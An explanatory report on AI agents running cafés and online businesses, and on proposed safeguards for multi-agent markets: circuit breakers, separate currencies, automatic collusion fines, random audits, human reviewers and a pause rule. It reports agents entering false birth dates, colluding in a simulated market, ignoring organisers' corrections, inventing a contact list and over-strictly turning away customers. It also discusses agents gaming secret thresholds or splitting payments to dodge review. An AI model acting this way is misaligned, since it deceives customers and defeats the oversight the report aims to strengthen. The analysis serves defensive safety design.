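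In Stockholm, a Gemini-based agent called Mona runs a café with human baristas. It found suppliers, hired staff and obtained permits, but also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggests that Mona forgot its earlier orders once they left its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had made over $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000, much of which went on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

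#### Agents that chose their own businesses

In the most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents also decided what kind of business to run. Three current models each ran five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account and tools for building a website and taking payments. Each had to deliver within 24 hours and could not contact strangers to sell to them.

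| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Every business lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have beaten all three, so profit over such a short period was a poor measure of business skill.

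Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to running real businesses. Its funeral-programme service brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Across Fable's five businesses, 1.7% of people who clicked on an advertisement bought something, compared with a typical 4% for human-run businesses. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. That would have nearly eliminated Fable's total loss of $1,013, assuming the same average price and ignoring the cost of delivering the extra orders. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 11 sales.

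The agents also differed in honesty, which a ranking by profit doesn't measure. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra had an average of about $15,500 in the bank after a simulated year of running a vending machine, and Claude Opus 5 had about $11,200. These agents had a year to recover their costs rather than 77 hours, and the simulation provided customers, whom the real businesses had to find themselves.

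### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the measure of AI's role depends partly on AI's judgment.

If the raters mistakenly credited Claude with leading a tenth of the work that people had led, a reported 26% would correspond to a true figure of about 18%. The same error would have made February's reported figure at least 10%, but it was under 1%, so a constant bias of this size cannot explain the rise.

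Some of the change between February and August could come from a growing bias in the models' ratings. If Claude did more of the coding and writing in August on projects that people still directed, a model that counted doing most of the work as leading it would make more mistakes in August. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

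Even work that Claude leads can have goals that people chose, as with Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

### Who held each role

| Case | Setter | Doer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Organisers, or the agents themselves every few weeks | Agents | Mostly the agents, with occasional human correction |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Owners and other researchers | Agents | Researchers |
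| Moltbook | An unknown mix of owners and agents | Agents, some perhaps posting their owners' words | Unclear |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic for the profit goal, Cash for targets | Agents, with people approving purchases and stocking shelves | Cash, customers and Anthropic |
| Andon Market and the café | Andon Labs for the profit goal, agents for the details | Agents and human staff | Customers, with people reviewing at least some decisions |
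| The 15 online businesses | Andon Labs for the profit goal, agents for the business idea | Agents | Customers |
| Anthropic's research | People, at least for the overall direction | People and Claude | Human supervisors, with AI models rating Claude's share |

The Village was the only case in which agents set the goals, did the work and judged the results. This happened only in the weeks when they chose their own goals, and little depended on the outcome. The businesses all had outside customers, so a bad decision soon showed up in the bank balance. Retail trading agents also work for account holders who can see their losses. None of these cases shows what happens when agents spend real money for years and only other agents judge the results.

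The businesses also had no comparison group, such as a second café in Stockholm with the same budget and a human manager. New shops and cafés often lose money under human owners too. The closest thing to a human benchmark is the 4% sales rate, but it describes typical online businesses, which may have had better-known products and more than three days to improve.

Published incidents are probably more dramatic than agents' usual behavior. At its mid-2026 size, the Village produced over 200 agent-hours of activity a day, while Kozobarich describes about a dozen incidents from more than a year. A newspaper will report an order for 3,000 gloves but not a month of correct bread orders. Companies also choose what to publish. Andon Labs offers a platform for running businesses with agents, so it has a reason to present the agents well, although it did publish all 15 losses.

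Lukas Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business and see where it fails. This would supply part of the missing comparison between agents and human managers, because both would face the same decisions on the same day. But customers and suppliers would respond only to the company's real decisions, so the copy could not show whether the agent's choices would have worked.

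## Proposed safeguards and how far they have been tested

When agents ran shops and cafés in 2025 and 2026, customers and staff could catch some of the agents' mistakes. Researchers have proposed safeguards, mostly borrowed from finance, auditing and law, for agents that lack such help. They have tried a few in experiments with language-model agents, but most are still designs.

### Circuit breakers without a price

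In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose circuit breakers for markets in which agents hire and pay one another. A chain reaction in such a market could finish before anyone noticed it. Since there may be no single price to watch, they suggest monitoring for agents suddenly transacting much more often, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, or agents creating new tools at a much faster rate.

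The response would depend on the danger. At first, the market's software would charge more for each transaction or limit how many requests the busiest agents could send. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity across the market. Full activity could resume only after an analysis had classified the anomaly and any necessary containment was in place.

Charging for transactions could prevent some trouble on its own. When Anthropic's agents competed for limited bandwidth, they sent 2.4 million requests in one run. At a hundredth of a cent each, those requests would have cost $240. But a fee works only on agents that have to stay within a budget, and agents with good reasons to send many requests would also have to pay it.

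Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. This should also weaken the magnet effect, because agents cannot race towards a threshold they cannot see. But honest agents cannot plan around a secret rule, and outsiders will find it hard to check that the market's operator applies it fairly. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful interests could capture the people or systems that run such a market.

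The proposal does not include a test. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena's order freeze, which helped prevent crashes in a simulated market but also stopped some groups of agents more than twice an hour when nothing was wrong. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a model that checks a group of agents after every step and can raise an alarm. The paper advises against using the alarm as an automatic kill switch, because a false alarm halts useful work. It recommends graded responses, or having a person decide where safety is at stake.

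A circuit breaker can stop only the agents its operator controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no operator can halt a failure spreading across several platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a general halt and other companies lost money.

### Separate markets for agents

Another way to limit contagion is to keep the market in which agents deal with each other separate from the rest of the economy. In an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call such a market a sandbox, and call it permeable if events inside it easily affect the world outside. They expect a highly permeable sandbox to emerge by default as companies connect their agents.

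A separate currency would make the boundary firmer. Suppose the grants fund's agents pay one another in tokens, and the fund's bank exchanges at most $10,000 of tokens for dollars each week. The agents could then spend no more than $10,000 of the donor's money a week, however many trades they made. People could supervise the exchange without following every trade.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a separate market would be useless if it were fully sealed off from the outside world. The fund's children need real books and lessons, and a bad lesson does the same harm whether the fund paid for it in tokens or dollars. A separate currency therefore limits financial losses but not the other harm that bad decisions cause.

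Competition will also tend to open the boundary, because each company gains by giving its own agents easier access to customers and money. Keeping a market separate therefore takes an agreement among many companies. Tomašev and colleagues think theory alone can't settle the design and call for supervised pilots, such as agents that manage the electricity on a university campus. A pilot of that size would show whether the exchange limits work, but probably not whether they would keep working under commercial pressure.

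### Written rules and automatic fines

The fund could easily add a rule against collusion to every agent's instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a rule works without enforcement. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise.

The experiment copies one by Lin and colleagues from 2024, in which two firms sold the same two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and a different product was cheaper to make for each firm. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity of it sold. If the firms compete, each sells about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other at a price of about 63, and earns 1,444 per round. If they divide the market so that each sells only its cheaper product,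 each can sell 60 units at a higher price of 70 and earn 1,800, which is 356 more per round.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market. One had no rules against collusion, and another had a written ban in the agents' prompts. In the third, a program checked public sales figures every round and punished signs of collusion. Penalties began with a warning, moved to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could end in suspension. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced its fines. The team ran each version 90 times, using three single-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

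| Average result or share of runs | No rules | Written ban | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Automatic sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat of a fine was rarely enough by itself. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

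#### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if

p × S ≥ G

where p is the chance that the program catches and punishes the firm, S is the loss when it does, and G is the gain from colluding. In the example, G is 356 and the lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630. That fine deters collusion only if it applies in at least 56% of the rounds in which the firms collude. A 75% fine needs to apply in only 26% of them.

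The same condition helps explain why punishment failed in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. Agents there reported too few crimes for the penalties to outweigh the gains, whereas the Cournot program could act without a victim's report.

#### The detector and the score

The experiment's main weakness is that the detector and the measure of success overlap. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and their program punished firms for the same two things. The agents changed the behaviour that the program punished, but customers benefit only if prices fall too. Lower profits are weak evidence that prices fell, because the fines themselves reduced profits. The agents also received advice on how to recover their good standing, which may account for some of the improvement.

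Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market is very simple. A useful follow-up would score each run by the prices customers paid, while the program kept monitoring market shares.

Their published rules also conflict with Tomašev and colleagues' advice to keep triggers secret. A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it, but knowing the exact threshold helps the agent stay just below it. The fund could publish its rules and penalties while keeping secret which reports it will check.

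### Different models in different roles

If one model sets the goals, does the work and judges the results, a single blind spot can affect all three steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* repeatedly recommends using different models instead. Evidence from AI judges and forecasters suggests this often helps only a little, because models from different developers share many errors.

Mixing models did not reduce collusion in the Cournot experiment either. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on the collusion scale and the single-model pairs 3.0. Both firms in a mixed pair still had the same incentive to divide the market. Mixing models is more likely to help when only one model makes a given mistake than when both gain from the same behaviour.

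An incident in the AI Village shows how an error can spread from one model to another. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents from more than one company spent four days looking for it. Each agent's reasoning was partly sensible, since a file with the right name is usually evidence that the list exists. The group needed a record of who had created the file and from what source.

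Using different models may also introduce bad habits. Emergence AI argues this, but its evidence, from its town of mixed models, is weak. A more certain drawback is that the fund would have to test several models. Before paying for that, the fund could give candidate evaluators a set of reports on projects known to have failed, then choose a combination of evaluators that miss different failures.

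### Outside tests and random audits

An outside anchor addresses the risk that everyone in the loop relies on the same false information, which adding more agents cannot solve. In the drift model, even weak corrections kept the fund's goal near the donor's intention, as long as they were regular.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the records of groups of agents to trace 95 failures, with AI tools helping to label the faults. In most cases the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. Agents detected the fault in about a third of the runs but never removed it. The study concludes that checking agents' beliefs against the outside environment would address these failures, while returning to a saved checkpoint would help in few of them. This may be because most faults entered early, so a later checkpoint would already contain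 them.

The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice and correct a fault. But it suggests that the fund should decide in advance what happens after an audit finds a problem. A false report that stays in the board agent's memory can influence the next budget even after an evaluator has flagged it.

#### How much to audit

Suppose a project claims that 200 children finished its course, and an outside tester visits ten of them, chosen at random. If 20% of the claims are false, the tester has an 89% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 5% are false, the chance is 40%. A small random audit is therefore likely to expose a large fraud, but it can't reliably measure a small one.

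Audits can also deter exaggeration, under the same condition as fines. Suppose an exaggerated report brings a project an extra $6,000, an audit has a 50% chance of exposing it, and the most the fund can take away is the project's $40,000 budget. To stop exaggeration from being profitable on average, the fund must audit at least 30% of projects, because at that rate the expected loss (0.3 × 0.5 × $40,000) equals the $6,000 gain.

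Taking away the whole budget would mainly punish the children. The fund could instead require outside approval for the project agent's future purchases, or replace the agent. These penalties deter an agent only if its instructions give it a reason to avoid them. Even without deterrence, audits are still useful because they find false reports before the fund acts on them.

The audits must also reach people or records that the agents do not control. Checking a report against the project's own attendance file shows only whether the agent copied the figures correctly. A tester who asks a child to read a page and explain it can see directly whether the child understands it, without relying on the project's reports.

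### Controls and who can apply them

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts safeguards by who has the power to use them. A company that runs every agent can change any of them. Companies that share a platform need to agree on safeguards, and on the open internet there may be nobody to enforce such an agreement.

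Many of its controls are simple, such as having agents pass each other a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In one illustration, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot writes a short request to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would make the booking agent stop and ask.

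Information entered in a form can still be false, and two organisations may interpret the same field differently. The grants fund might use "completed" to mean that a child passed a test, while a tutoring company's agent uses it to mean that she opened every page. The fund and the company would have to agree on a definition and test their agents together. Forms also leave less room for unexpected facts, such as a teacher's remark that half the class was ill.

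A waiting period between a decision and a payment gives people time to cancel a mistake, though it also delays every correct payment. When someone orders an agent to stop, the order must also reach any other agents it has started, or they may keep working unsupervised. A time limit on each agent's permissions provides a backup if the order fails.

The report leaves each organisation to decide which of these controls are worth the cost. Some are based on experiments, but nobody has tested the full set together. An organisation can do this to some extent by deliberately introducing faults before launch. For example, the donor could insert a false project report and check whether the evaluators approve it, whether money moves, and whether stopping the project agent also stops the agents it has hired.

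### Putting a person back in the loop

The simplest response to all these problems is to have a person approve important decisions. She may know things the agents don't, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit gives her a reason to be careful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that neither threat works on an agent.

#### How approval becomes a formality

The evidence on people who supervise machines is discouraging. Shavit and colleagues warn of hasty approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* draws on research going back to the 1990s to describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop checking it. Over time, people may also lose the skills needed to spot errors.

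This gets worse as agents work faster. Suppose the fund's ten project agents each propose 50 payments a day. If a careful check takes six minutes, checking all 500 would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six full-time reviewers could do. One person working eight hours would have about 58 seconds per payment.

The fund could ask her to approve only payments above $1,000. If those are 5% of the total, she would have 25 to review each day, which would take two and a half hours. Agents might then split large purchases into smaller ones, either to avoid delay or because small orders had gone through more easily before. A limit on total payments to each supplier would catch most of these split purchases.

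The fund can also test its reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests adding known errors to the queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches 12 out of 20, her estimated detection rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. Repeating the test with fewer cases a day would show how much of the problem is due to overload. If the queue grows too long for her to check properly, the fund should slow the agents down or hire another reviewer.

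#### People as the last of three tiers

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI overseers monitor all activity and flag anything suspicious. Other automated systems would place temporary holds and gather evidence, and human experts would see only the cases that were new, complex or very important.

Having AI overseers flag payments for human review uses people's time well, but the reviewers see only what is flagged. If the overseers miss the same kinds of harmful payment as the agents they monitor, those payments will never reach a person, and the reviewers may take a short queue to mean that everything is fine. Sending them a small random sample of unflagged payments would help. If 1 in 200 unflagged payments is bad, a person who carefully checks 300 chosen at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one.

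A human reviewer also needs the power to act on what she finds. Knight Capital's staff saw losses growing but had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Agents in the AI Village disregarded some of the organisers' corrections, so a reviewer who can only send agents messages may not be able to stop them.

#### The objection from human institutions

Sceptics can reply that closed human institutions fail in much the same way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings, and agencies, banks and investors often relied on similar assumptions about house prices. People filled every role, but few had both the independence and the incentive to object.

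This is a good argument against treating a human signature as a safeguard in itself, but it doesn't show that agents are no worse than human institutions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recognises that many lessons from human organisations carry over, such as not letting the same person propose and approve a payment. But an operator can copy one flawed agent a thousand times, and the copies can act before a human committee has met. Problems in human institutions also get out when employees talk to journalists, resign or tell a friend, and some of the ratings agencies' own analysts had doubts.

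The fund should therefore choose a person who can bring in information the agents don't have. A retired head teacher who visits two projects each month may protect the fund better than an accountant who approves 500 payments a day.

### A pause rule for the grants fund

The grants fund is an example of how several of these safeguards might fit together. The design below adds an outside reading test and two human trustees, so the loop is no longer fully closed. The trustees do not run the fund but can restart it after a pause.

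#### What to measure

The trigger is a project's evaluator score minus its result on the schools' reading test, both on a scale from 0 to 100. A large positive difference means the reports look better than the children's reading.

Suppose that in ordinary quarters the gap is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The fund checks ten projects every quarter, which makes 40 checks a year. The table shows the trade-off for a project whose reports inflate its score by 15 points.

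| Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the inflated project in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 2.7 | 50% |
| 20 points | 0.9 | 31% |
| 25 points | 0.2 | 16% |

A threshold of 20 points seems a reasonable start. It gives a false alarm in 2.3% of checks and a 77% chance of catching the inflated project within a year, if each quarter's errors are independent. For comparison, *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) measured a false-alarm rate below 2% for an automatic halt on harmless tasks. Those false alarms came from plans with cautious wording, such as a reminder to verify a user's permission. The fund should avoid a trigger that goes off because a report honestly mentions problems.

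The trustees could vary the threshold between 15 and 25 points without telling the agents. Otherwise a project agent might learn that inflating its score by 10 points is fairly safe.

#### Which agents pause

When one project crosses the threshold, its agent can no longer make new commitments, while the other nine projects carry on. That agent still pays for lessons, wages and books that the fund has already approved, so the children don't lose their teacher because of a suspicious number.

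If three or more projects cross the threshold in the same quarter, the evaluators or the test may be at fault. The board agent then stops moving money and changing targets, and every project continues on its last approved budget. The evaluators keep scoring so that the trustees can compare the scores with new evidence.

A separate hard limit on daily spending always applies. Without it, a project agent that expected a pause might rush to spend its money beforehand, as investors sell ahead of a trading halt. Unusual payments below the limit wait two days so that someone can cancel them.

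#### How often false alarms would stop the fund

If a single alarm halted the whole fund, false alarms would halt it in about one in five quarters. Under the three-project rule, they would do so only about once in 200 years, assuming errors are independent.

That figure is far too optimistic, because one difficult test can affect every project. Suppose the schools set an unusually hard test once every five years, or one quarter in 20, and it lowers all the results by 15 points. In that quarter, each project has a 31% chance of a false alarm, and the chance that at least three cross the threshold is 64%. False alarms would stop the fund about once every seven or eight years, almost always because of the hard test.

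The fund would probably tolerate that. False alarms at single projects are more common, but if the trustees resolve each one within two weeks, the projects together lose less than 0.4% of the time in which they could make new commitments.

If the fund instead applied a test with the same 2.3% false-alarm rate to each project's payments every day, it would get about 83 false alarms a year, and the trustees would soon start dismissing them. For daily checks, a short delay is therefore a better automatic response than a pause.

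#### Who restarts it

The board agent should not restart the fund, because a mistaken target may have caused the alarm. The measurements cannot be used to identify the cause. If the evaluators became too generous and raised every score by 15 points, the gaps would be the same as after a hard test, and the chance of a halt would be the same 64%.

The trustees can check whether the test was hard or the evaluators were generous by looking at schools outside the programme. Results there would also be lower if the test was hard, but not if the evaluators were generous. The trustees can also ask a few children to read aloud and explain what they have read. If the test was hard, the trustees adjust the results and restart the fund. If the evaluators were wrong, they correct the scores and remove the false conclusions from the board agent's memory before it sets another budget.

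Either trustee can order a pause, but both must approve a restart. If they do nothing for 30 days, approved lessons continue but the board agent stays paused. An automatic restart would let the fund resume without anyone having found out why it stopped, though it would be more convenient.
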